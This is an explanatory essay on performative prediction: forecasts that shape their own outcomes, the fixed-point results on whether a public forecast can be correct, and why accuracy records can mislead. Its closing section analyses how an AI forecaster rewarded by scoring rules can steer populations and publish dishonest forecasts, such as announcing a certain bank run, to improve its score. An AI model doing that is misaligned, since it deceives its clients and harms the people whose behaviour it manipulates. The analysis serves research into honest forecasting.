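# Trusting an AI system's forecasts about a population it is itself shaping

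## Why a correct forecast may prove little when the forecaster has influence

In computer science, a performative prediction is one that affects the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments cause the default. The bank's records then contain a correct prediction, but they do not show whether the rating reflected anything about the applicant.

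Economists and sociologists recognized this problem long before anyone built such models. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a forecast of the economy, published with enough authority and reach, would alter economic activity and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. The philosopher Karl Popper later used the term "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the predicted event. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists this term among several for the same idea. Until Perdomo and colleagues proposed a formal framework in 2020, the standard theory in machine learning assumed that a model's predictions had no effect on the process that generated its data.

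Checking forecasts against outcomes normally assumes that the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. Anyone can judge how much a weather forecaster knows by comparing several hundred forecasts, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain, with the weather that followed. This comparison is fair because the forecasts don't change the weather. But when people can respond to a forecast, or an institution treats them differently because of it, a correct forecast may mean that the forecaster understood the population or that the forecast helped produce the result. Similarly, an incorrect forecast could mean that the forecaster misunderstood the population or that the forecast helped prevent the predicted result.

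### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The best-known illustration is the invented Last National Bank in Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is flourishing in 1932, with plenty of liquid assets, when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Without the rumour it would have survived for years. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by astronomers' predictions. He calls the result "a reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along.

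A self-fulfilling forecast is one whose use or publication moves the outcome towards what the forecaster predicted. Merton's definition was narrower because it required the belief to be false at the start. The philosophical article *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* drops that requirement with good reason, since a belief can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. A careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started a similar one. Similarly, a teacher's confidence may make a pupil succeed even if the pupil would otherwise have found some other motivation.

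A self-defeating forecast is one whose use or publication moves the outcome away from the prediction. Merton mentioned this type only in a footnote, calling it the "suicidal prophecy". Fybish and Susnjak use a hospital example throughout their review. A model estimates which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, and staff follow up with those at high risk, which keeps them from returning. The model's predictions for these patients are then counted as errors, even though they led to the follow-up that helped.

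### Private and public predictions

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody sees or acts on, from public ones, which somebody publishes or acts on. Only public predictions can affect the outcome. In this technical sense, a risk score that only a judge reads is public, and so is a score that no person reads but software uses to order a list of videos. A public prediction may still have no effect, for example if nobody finds it credible enough to use.

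Private predictions are easy to check. A research team could seal its forecast of next year's school drop-outs in an envelope and compare it with the actual number a year later. But an institution that pays for forecasts wants to use them, and using a forecast can change the outcome, which makes the later count hard to interpret. Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction could still come true. Mathematically, this depends on whether there is a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after it is published. Even if there is one, we still don't know whether a particular correct forecast reflects knowledge of the people concerned.

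### Four cases behind two records

Suppose a university uses a model to forecast what share of 10,000 new students will leave within a year. The forecast is 40 per cent in each of the four cases below. The figures are invented. The middle column of percentages is the only one that nobody at the university can see.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome had nobody used the forecast | Outcome observed | What happened |
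|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% | The forecast was right and its use changed nothing |
| B | 40% | 30% | 40% | The forecast was too high, and its use drove out another 1,000 students |
| C | 40% | 40% | 25% | The forecast was right, and its use kept 1,500 students |
| D | 40% | 25% | 25% | The forecast was too high and its use changed nothing |

In case B, advisers might have given up on the students the model marked as likely to leave. In case C, they might have offered those students tutoring. An observer who has only the forecast and the outcome cannot tell A from B, because both look like successes, even though in B the model was wrong by ten percentage points and did harm. Nor can the observer tell C from D, which both look like failures, even though in C the model was exactly right and did good.

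The arithmetic shows why. Write F for the forecast, U for the outcome without its use and O for the observed outcome. Then

F − O = (F − U) − (O − U).

The left side is the visible gap, and the right side contains the forecast's original error and the change that its use produced. In case B these are 10 and 10, so they cancel. In case C they are 0 and −15, and in case D they are 15 and 0, so both cases leave a gap of 15 points. The observer has one equation and two unknowns. A larger population of students would reduce the role of chance, but the observer still could not see U.

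So a single accuracy figure mixes up three questions: whether the forecast was right before anyone used it, what using it changed, and whether forecast and outcome now agree. The university can answer only the last from its ordinary records. Which question matters most depends on who is asking. A dean who wants fewer students to leave cares mainly about what using the model changed. Someone deciding whether to rely on the same model at another university, where advisers will respond differently, needs to know whether the forecast was right before anyone used it.

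Even the middle column would not fully show the advisers' influence, because the figures are totals. A change of zero in case A could mean that advisers had no influence, or that they drove out 500 students and kept 500 others who would have left.

The philosophical article on self-fulfilling prophecies uses an imagined police force to show how case B can persist. A software error has made a city's forecasts of crime "hotspots" essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, where they record more offences because more of them are there to notice. After a month the forecasts look good, and she trusts them more. A second captain uses the same forecasts only to share out the hard shifts, without changing how many officers patrol each area. She finds that recorded crime doesn't match the forecasts and starts to question them. A third spares her officers stress by keeping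 them away from the hotspots. Little crime is recorded there, so she also sees that something is wrong.

The article concludes that self-fulfilling forecasts are especially dangerous because their errors go unnoticed, whereas self-defeating ones leave a visible mismatch. The first claim is persuasive, but the second needs qualifying because a mismatch alone is not enough to distinguish C from D. A hospital that treated every mismatch as a fault might scrap a readmission model that was both accurate and useful.

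The police example also shows that a forecast can change the record without changing behaviour. People in the first captain's precinct may have committed no more offences than before. The same happens when a teacher who expects a pupil to do well marks the pupil's essay more generously. A forecast can therefore influence both the outcome and how it is measured.

### How forecasts reach the people they are about

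Publishing a forecast is the oldest way for a forecaster to influence the outcome. Navigation services such as Google Maps show drivers the expected traffic on each road, and *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses route forecasts as a standard example, in which drivers avoid the road with predicted congestion and the congestion disappears. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a forecast of light traffic can also attract enough drivers to fill the road.

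An institution can also act on a forecast about one person, who may never see it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed tool that alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition. If early treatment prevents the illness, a good alert will look like a false alarm. An outside evaluation in 2021 found that the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. Successful treatment might explain some of the apparent false alarms, but not the missed patients, because no alert went out that could have changed their care.

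On a platform such as YouTube, forecasts influence viewers through ranking and recommendation. Software predicts which video a viewer will like and displays it prominently, which itself makes a click more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that Morgenstern worried about one central forecast of the whole economy, whereas a platform makes a separate prediction for each person, and the many small effects add up across the population.

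A conversation with an AI system can combine forecast and advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a planned restaurant is likely to survive its first year may get an estimate and a recommendation in the same reply, and may drop the plan because of them. The restaurant then never opens, so the estimate can't be checked. Outside observers also have no common list of forecasts to check, since each estimate goes to one reader in a private exchange.

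Retraining carries these effects into the next version of the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data and its deployment then changes the population that supplies the next data. Companies such as Upstart, for example, use machine learning to predict whether loan applicants can repay, but a lender observes repayment only among applicants who received a loan. If the model wrongly rejects some kind of applicant, the new data will contain few cases that could correct it. In policing, the new data can be actively misleading, because police patrol where the model forecasts crime and record more crime where they patrol. Developers who retrain the model on those records treat the result of earlier forecasts as independent evidence for later ones.

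### Predictions that nobody can contest

For the person a forecast concerns, the missing column is a legal problem as well as a statistical one. Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue in *The Prediction Society* that privacy and data protection law is badly prepared for it. Many such laws give people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves, which works for a wrong address. But a prediction that someone will default or commit a crime is neither true nor false when it is made, so the person cannot prove it wrong. Matsumi and Solove call this the unfalsifiability problem.

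Waiting does not necessarily help, because of what Matsumi and Solove call the preemptive intervention problem. The institution acts before the predicted event can occur, which removes the test. An applicant who never receives the loan can neither repay it nor default on it. A defendant jailed before trial cannot show that he would have come to court on his own. In the table, the observed outcome is now missing too, at least for the people the prediction affected most. Matsumi and Solove add that predictions from past data prolong past patterns, and that decisions based on a prediction can help bring it about.

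Courts already face versions of this problem. On his TeachPrivacy blog, Solove discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant challenged the use of a score that rated him at high risk of committing further crimes. The defendant argued that the score denied him an individualised sentence because it drew on statistics about other people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the trial judge kept final discretion. The ruling settled who was responsible for the sentence but gave the defendant no way to show that the score was wrong about him.

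According to a review of the draft article on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, others had made most of these points before, but intervention does make a prediction's accuracy even harder to test. The argument is strongest for individuals, because even without intervention, one person's conduct cannot refute a probability of 40 per cent, which is compatible with either result. It is weaker for groups, because an institution can keep a randomly chosen holdout group, for whom the system makes predictions that nobody sees or uses. The institution can then estimate how accurate the predictions are and what acting on them changes. The applicant who was denied a loan still cannot prove the prediction wrong in his own case.

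### How much influence a forecast has

Some forecasts, though, have no detectable effect on the people they describe. *What do our results on messaging high-risk drivers mean for the District?* (The Lab @ DC, 2025) describes a model that used traffic-camera tickets to identify the vehicles in Washington, D.C. at highest risk of a crash. The Lab randomly chose some of these vehicles and sent their owners a text message, a letter or both, with a comparison of their risk and other drivers'. It found no effect on crashes or tickets after three months or after twelve. Drivers interviewed separately had called the messages compelling, so their opinion was a poor guide to the messages' effect. The messages probably did little to distort the later crash record, which makes the model easier to check.

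Results in education vary. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, published in 2023. That figure measures the effect of the whole programme, including its advisers, rather than the predictions alone. A 2023 observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school drop-outs suggested that it had little or no effect. Sometimes staff don't act on a tool's output. In a 2009 pilot study, caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

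In the most extreme cases, a forecast almost entirely determines the outcome. Doctors may predict from neurological tests that a patient in a coma will die or be left with a severe disorder of consciousness, and may withdraw life support for that reason. The patient's death is then no evidence that the test was right, even if everyone involved understood the connection and acted in the patient's interest. If doctors withdraw life support after every such result, the test will have a perfect record, but no one will learn whether some of those patients would have recovered.

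## Mathematical results on whether a public forecast can be correct

In the 1920s many economists hoped that advances in statistics would let them forecast the economy. Morgenstern argued that published forecasts invalidate themselves. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, this led him to conclude in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone.

A forecaster might try to allow for the public's reaction. Suppose she expects 50 per cent of a town to vote but knows that publishing this figure will bring out more people, so she publishes 55 per cent instead. That figure causes its own reaction, which she must also allow for, and the corrections seem to have no end. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to a critic, Grunberg and Modigliani identify this infinite regress as the original reason for believing that correct public predictions might be impossible.

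Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices. In the same year, the political scientist Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. All three described the public's reaction with a response function R, where R(p) is the outcome when a forecaster publishes p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. They proved that such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

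### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

The proof is short when forecast and outcome are both shares between 0 and 1. The gap R(p) − p is the outcome minus the forecast. It can't be negative when the forecast is 0, because no share is below 0, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 1, because no share is above 1. Since R is continuous, the gap changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a harder result in topology.

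In a hypothetical town, residents are more likely to join a clean-up day if they expect others to come. If the forecast is that a share p of residents will come, the share who do is R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 40 per cent brings out 50 per cent of residents, so it is too low. A forecast of 80 per cent brings out 70 per cent, so it is too high. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, so 60 per cent is the only correct forecast.

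The correct private prediction may differ from the correct public forecast. Suppose 50 per cent of residents would come without any forecast. A forecaster who knew the town perfectly would write 50 per cent in a sealed envelope, but publishing that number would bring out 55 per cent. If she publishes 60 per cent, she overstates the undisturbed turnout by ten points and also raises turnout by ten points, so the error and the effect cancel, as in case B of the university example. The theorem of 1954 guarantees that some forecast will match its outcome, but the match may result from this kind of cancellation, which makes a record of accurate forecasts hard to interpret.

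In the clean-up example, a forecaster who starts at 50 per cent and always publishes the last outcome as her next forecast will publish 55, 57.5, 58.75 and so on, approaching 60. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the theorem applied only when corrections converge like this. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani called his view a misunderstanding. If the response is R(p) = 1 − p, for example, corrections that start from 30 per cent alternate between 70 and 30 for ever, yet 50 per cent is still a fixed point. A forecaster who knows R can solve R(p) = p and publish 50 per cent at once.

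R is hard to know, however. The economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know both how people behave and how far they will believe her. Suppose the town's residents would have expected a turnout of 40 per cent on their own, and half of them now ignore the forecast. The response weakens to R(p) = 0.4 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast falls from 60 per cent to about 53. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that, in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

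### When several forecasts would be correct

A response function can also have more than one fixed point. For example, few workers may risk striking unless they expect many others to join. Suppose 20 per cent strike when forecast participation is below 40 per cent, 80 per cent strike when it is above 60 per cent, and participation rises in a straight line between those two forecasts. Forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent would then each come true.

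A forecaster who knows this and cares only about being correct can publish any of the three. If she publishes 20 per cent, the strike fails, whereas publishing 80 per cent leads most of the workforce to walk out. Either forecast would be correct, but her choice determines how many workers strike.

The middle forecast is unstable. If she publishes 51 per cent, 53 per cent strike. If she then publishes each result as her next forecast, participation rises to 59, then 77, then 80 per cent. If she starts with a forecast of 49 per cent, the same process lowers participation to 20 per cent.

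Palacio-Vera's own model helps explain which populations give a forecaster this much influence. In it, "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, do what they expect most others to do, while "hermits", such as drivers who avoid congested roads, do the opposite. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. A group with many hermits settles into a state that doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how many people believe her. Among trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible. A correct forecast about trackers is therefore much weaker evidence that the forecaster understood them.

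### Responses that jump

Critics have questioned whether the theorem applies to people. The philosophical article *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon misapplied Brouwer's theorem and that his proof depends on assumptions about society. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, *In short* (1998), the physicist John Barrow objected that the theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. Voting is a discrete choice because a person either votes or stays at home.

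The fact that turnout is a whole number of people causes only a small error by itself. In a town of 10,000 voters, it may mean that no forecast is exactly right. But if raising the forecast by one voter never changes turnout by more than one voter, some forecast will be wrong by at most one voter, by much the same argument as before.

Large jumps are more serious, and institutions create them whenever they act on a threshold. Suppose a school tutors every pupil whose forecast risk of dropping out is 50 per cent or more, and that 60 per cent of a group of pupils drop out without tutoring and 30 per cent with it. If the forecast for the group is 50 per cent or more, the pupils are tutored and 30 per cent drop out. If it is lower, they are not tutored and 60 per cent drop out, so every possible forecast is wrong. Juan Carlos Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,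 Social Events* that school counsellors often use fixed thresholds to decide which students receive extra attention.

### Models that retrain on data they have changed

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered a single forecast of a single total. Machine learning models make a prediction for each person, and those predictions can change the information the models use as well as the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. Developers also can't assume that any version of their model would predict perfectly, even if its predictions were kept private.

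Perdomo and three colleagues extended the theory to such models in 2020. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the data D(θ) that the population produces once the model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)),

which is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces.

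When a model affects the data it predicts, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no alternative has a lower error on the data that this model produces. It is performatively optimal if no alternative has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that it would itself produce.

The clean-up day shows the difference. Suppose the forecaster gives every resident the same probability p of coming and measures her error by the Brier score, one of several formulas for grading probability forecasts, known as scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if the resident comes, 0 if not). With R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the average error is 0.3 − 0.1p.

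| Forecast | Turnout that follows | Average squared error | Lowest error possible at that turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Only the 60 per cent forecast is stable, because the last two columns agree only for that forecast. But the optimal forecast is 100 per cent, even though it overstates turnout by 20 points. It brings out so many residents that their behaviour becomes more uniform, which lowers the average error. A forecaster who minimised this error would therefore knowingly publish a wrong number.

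When data change, developers usually retrain. The main theorem of 2020 gives a condition under which repeated retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state it, the condition involves three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. A second number, γ, measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. The third, β, measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which training adjusts the model. Retraining converges if

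ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so after k rounds the distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original. The proof shows that one round of retraining brings any two different models closer together, so with repeated retraining they converge to the same point.

For squared error in the clean-up example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Here ε is 0.5, and each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 60 per cent, as in the sequence 50, 55, 57.5. In the strike example, ε is 3, and where retraining ends depends on the starting forecast. With R(p) = 1 − p, ε is 1, and retraining alternates for ever. In the school example, no finite ε exists at the tutoring threshold.

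Perdomo and colleagues showed that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's three assumptions fails. The assumptions are also hard to check. Developers can't estimate ε from data collected under one model, because ε describes how people would respond to a different one. Economists know this problem from the Lucas critique of 1976.

### Why data from a stable model cannot refute it

Developers can check whether a model is stable without running an experiment. They collect data while the model is in use, train the best alternative on those data, and see whether its error is lower. If it isn't, the model is stable.

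But passing this check reveals little about how people would behave under other forecasts. Suppose the forecaster publishes 20 per cent before each of 100 strikes, and 20 per cent of workers join each one. These records give an excellent estimate of R(0.2) but no information about R at any other forecast, so an analyst could not learn from them that 80 per cent would have joined after a forecast of 80 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

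It is much harder to show that a model is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that developers would have to compare every possible model on the data that each would produce. To do that, they would have to deploy the alternatives or already know how the population responds.

Analysts can still use the records to detect that a model isn't stable, and by trying a richer kind of model they may find patterns that the developers missed. But no number of records can show whether people would have behaved differently under another model.

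### Learning and steering

A fall in performative risk can come from two sources, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with a simple identity. Let φ be the model in use and θ a proposed replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on people as they behave now, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by people's response to the new model. A developer who makes this term negative is steering, which means lowering forecast error by changing the population instead of learning more about it.

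In the clean-up day example, suppose the forecaster switches her forecast from 60 to 100 per cent. At the current turnout of 60 per cent, the new forecast has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the old one. After residents respond, its error is 0.20, so the bracketed term is −0.20. Her measured error has fallen from 0.24 to 0.20, even though her forecast now describes the undisturbed town less accurately.

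Developers can also use the identity to estimate steering. Before deploying a new model, they can calculate its error on data collected under the old one, which is the first term. After deployment, they can measure the total. The difference is the estimate of steering, as long as nothing else changed the population in the meantime. But the old model shaped the data too, so a low first term shows only that the developers have learned how people behave under that model. People might behave differently without it.

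### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The tutoring example showed that a forecaster can't always find a single correct number. Calibration is a weaker goal, which requires only that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always get close to calibration, however people respond, with about as much data and computing as ordinary machine learning needs. His theorem also covers multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match outcomes on average within every group on a chosen list, such as girls or pupils from one district. It applies where predictions affect outcomes but leave the information about each person unchanged. It requires outcomes to lie within a fixed range but makes no assumption about continuity.

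The proof uses results from online prediction, a kind of repeated game. In each round the forecaster publishes a forecast, and an opponent who has seen it chooses the outcome. Researchers already had algorithms that stay calibrated on average even when the opponent is trying to make them fail. A population that reacts to forecasts can't be harder to forecast than such an opponent, so the same algorithms work for it.

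One of them, called K29, starts each new person's forecast by adding up its past errors for every possible forecast p, giving more weight to similar people and to past forecasts close to p. It then selects a forecast for which the sum is zero. Past overestimates and underestimates cancel there, so the new outcome can't reinforce an existing bias. If past forecasts were too low on balance at every p, the algorithm selects 1, and if they were too high on balance at every p, it selects 0.

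If the sum is positive at one end of the range and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between, for the same reason as in the 1954 proof. Here, however, people's responses need not be continuous, because the forecaster chooses the weights and can make those continuous.

After n people, the forecaster has n versions of her prediction rule, and she picks one at random for each new person. The remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With ten calibration tests and a million people, the average discrepancy would be at most about 0.012 by Perdomo's formula for K29, with 95 per cent confidence.

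The tutoring example shows why the forecaster needs randomness. She could forecast a 49 per cent chance of dropping out for about 65 per cent of the pupils and 50 per cent for the rest. The average forecast and the overall drop-out rate would both be about 49 per cent, but 60 per cent of the first group would drop out, compared with 30 per cent of the second. An auditor who grouped nearby forecasts together would miss the problem, but one who checked the two forecasts separately would find it. K29's guarantee covers only tests that change gradually with the forecast, so it doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

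Perdomo then showed that such forecasts can have little value. He proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, multicalibrated forecasts are also stable compared with any set of rival models whose predictions are among the calibration tests. Developers therefore can't use the data to show that a rival would have done better if they had deployed it.

In his example, any forecast up to 50 per cent leads to an outcome one percentage point higher, and any forecast above 50 per cent leads to an outcome one point lower. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50 per cent and a number very slightly above it can pass every gradual calibration test to within any margin she chooses. Yet her average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this population, while a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent would have an error of only 0.01. Her forecasts also explain none of the variance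 in what people do.

In a hypothetical group of commuters, half always take the bus and half never do, but anyone who hears a forecast of 50 per cent decides by tossing a coin. If a forecaster tells everyone 50 per cent, about half of them take the bus, and the same is true in every age group and district. She passes every calibration test, with a squared error of 0.25. If she instead told the regular riders 100 per cent and the others 0 per cent, she would always be right and her error would be 0.

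But she can't discover these habits from her own records, because everyone in them tossed a coin. An analyst with the same records would conclude that the commuters are unpredictable, when only the forecast makes them so. Perdomo warns that such data may lead an observer to think that the predictor has no influence and is simply very good. Calibration is still somewhat useful to people using the forecasts, who can rely on "50 per cent" to mean half of cases while the system remains in use, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecaster knows anything about individual people.

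### When a trial misleads about the wider population

Most of these results assume that the forecaster can observe the whole population, but developers usually train and test a model on a sample first. Rodemann and colleagues analyse this case in *Performative Learning Theory*. Their example is a navigation company that tries a new model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The selected drivers and the wider population may both react to the predictions, and they may react differently.

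The worst case in their analysis occurs when a sample fulfils the predictions but the wider population negates them. For example, an employment agency's model might forecast that 30 per cent of jobseekers will find work within six months, when 40 per cent would have done so without the forecast. In a trial with 1,000 people, 100 who would have found work become discouraged and stop looking, so the result matches the forecast exactly. After the national release, the forecast instead leads 10 per cent of jobseekers to find work that they would otherwise have missed, so 50 per cent succeed. The forecast is now wrong by 20 points, twice the error it would have had if it had not been released.

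The larger the share of people who change their behaviour because of the predictions, the larger the error that Rodemann and colleagues cannot rule out. They calculate this share in the sample and use it to estimate the share in the wider population.

Rodemann and colleagues applied the method to German labour market records from 1975 to 2017, using a model that assigns job training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Assigning more people to training weakened the guarantee about how well the model would generalise. An agency that wants its predictions to help many people therefore has to accept less certainty about how well its model generalises. But they also found that retraining on the altered sample can improve the guarantee.

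These results limit the possible error, but they don't show that samples and populations usually react in opposite ways. They also require a count of the people who reacted. A navigation company can see many drivers leave their planned route after a congestion warning, but an employment agency can't see which trainees would have found work anyway, so it needs separate evidence about the training's effect. Either way, the estimate is useful only if people in the trial react about as often as everyone else.

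### Whether stability is the right aim

De Unánue and Sobrino, who build models for governments, argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) that the search for stable points is misguided and that the right response is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". In their view, a model, the staff who use it and the population keep changing one another, so the best model this year may not be the best next year. For instance, when a prosecutor's office uses scores to prioritise cases, it changes which witnesses its staff interview and which evidence they analyse. The basic 2020 framework leaves out this history because it assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter what came before it.

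De Unánue and Sobrino would instead judge a model by whether it works better than the organisation's current practice. They describe a system for reducing pretrial detention that its developers compared with the rule court services already used. The system led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. De Unánue and Sobrino count this as success, even though nobody showed that the model was optimal.

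Stability is a poor goal in itself. In the strike example, forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent are both stable, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. Perdomo similarly argues that researchers need to reconsider what predictions are for.

The objection is weaker against using fixed points to work out what a forecasting record can show. An organisation that revises its model every year still observes people only under the models it has used. To compare a model with current practice, it also needs to know what current practice would have achieved with the same people over the same period. De Unánue and Sobrino say that nobody can observe what would have happened without a model once it is in use. That is true for the whole population, but a holdout group can provide an estimate if other people's reactions to the model don't also change how the holdout group behaves.

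## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has reason to do

The clean-up forecaster can lower her average error by publishing 100 per cent, even though she knows that only 80 per cent of residents will then come. Some AI researchers worry that a system trained for accuracy could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019, collected under LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*), people at a company with a general-purpose prediction machine begin to ask whether it will make its own predictions come true.

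### Why honest reports normally score best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probability she actually believes. The Brier score, on which lower is better, has this property. If she believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent and reports p, her expected score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 reflects the uncertainty of the weather, which she can't change. She can reduce only the first term, which is smallest when she reports 70 per cent. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, is also proper. Developers use a version of it to train large language models.

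Both rules depend on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of it to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. If the forecast does have influence, the probability of the event becomes R(p), and the expected Brier score is

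(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

The first term measures how wrong the public forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it now depends on the forecast too.

On the clean-up day, where R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 and a forecast of 100 per cent scores 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 (lower is better). The first term is the penalty for being wrong, and the second is smaller when the residents are more predictable. Publishing 100 per cent instead of 60 adds 0.04 to the first term but takes 0.08 off the second.

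If two forecasters worked in identical towns, and one always published 60 per cent and the other 100 per cent, a client who compared their average scores would hire the second, even though her forecasts were less truthful. A calibration check would reveal her exaggeration. Using the logarithmic score would reduce it, because its penalty for false certainty has no limit, but the best-scoring forecast would still be about 82 per cent, after which about 71 per cent of residents would come.

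In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found the same conflict in a model of an adviser and a user. Chan also constructed a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model where the user can carry out audits.

### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

The clean-up example illustrates a general problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are populations in which exactly one public forecast would be correct but a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when people respond only weakly to the forecast. The proof assumes that the forecaster knows how people respond, that the client doesn't, and that the forecaster cares only about her expected score.

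They then consider a response function drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions. With probability one, no forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent is both correct and the best-scoring one. The Brier score shows why. At a fixed point, a small increase in the forecast changes the expected score at the rate

R′(p)(1 − 2p),

where R′(p) is the slope of the response function. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the event has a probability of exactly 50 per cent. Otherwise the forecaster can improve her score by moving slightly away from the truth. In the clean-up example the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, so exaggerating turnout helps.

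The example that Oesterheld and colleagues give of a bank run shows how much can be at stake. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond so that the actual probability is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent both have an expected score of 0.09. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6 per cent and the expected score falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. A system that chose its forecasts by expected Brier score would therefore announce that a run is certain, although the bank would have survived nine times out of ten after a forecast of 10 per cent.

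The error is limited when the forecast's influence is limited. For the Brier score and two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most the sensitivity ε times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. On the clean-up day ε is 0.5, so a forecast of 100 per cent can be wrong by at most 25 points, and it is wrong by 20. If ε were 0.1, the error could not exceed five points. The bound requires a smooth response, so it doesn't apply to the school that starts tutoring at a fixed threshold.

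A client who knows an upper limit on ε can reduce the error further by choosing a different scoring rule. With two possible outcomes, some proper rules make the error as small as the client likes. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

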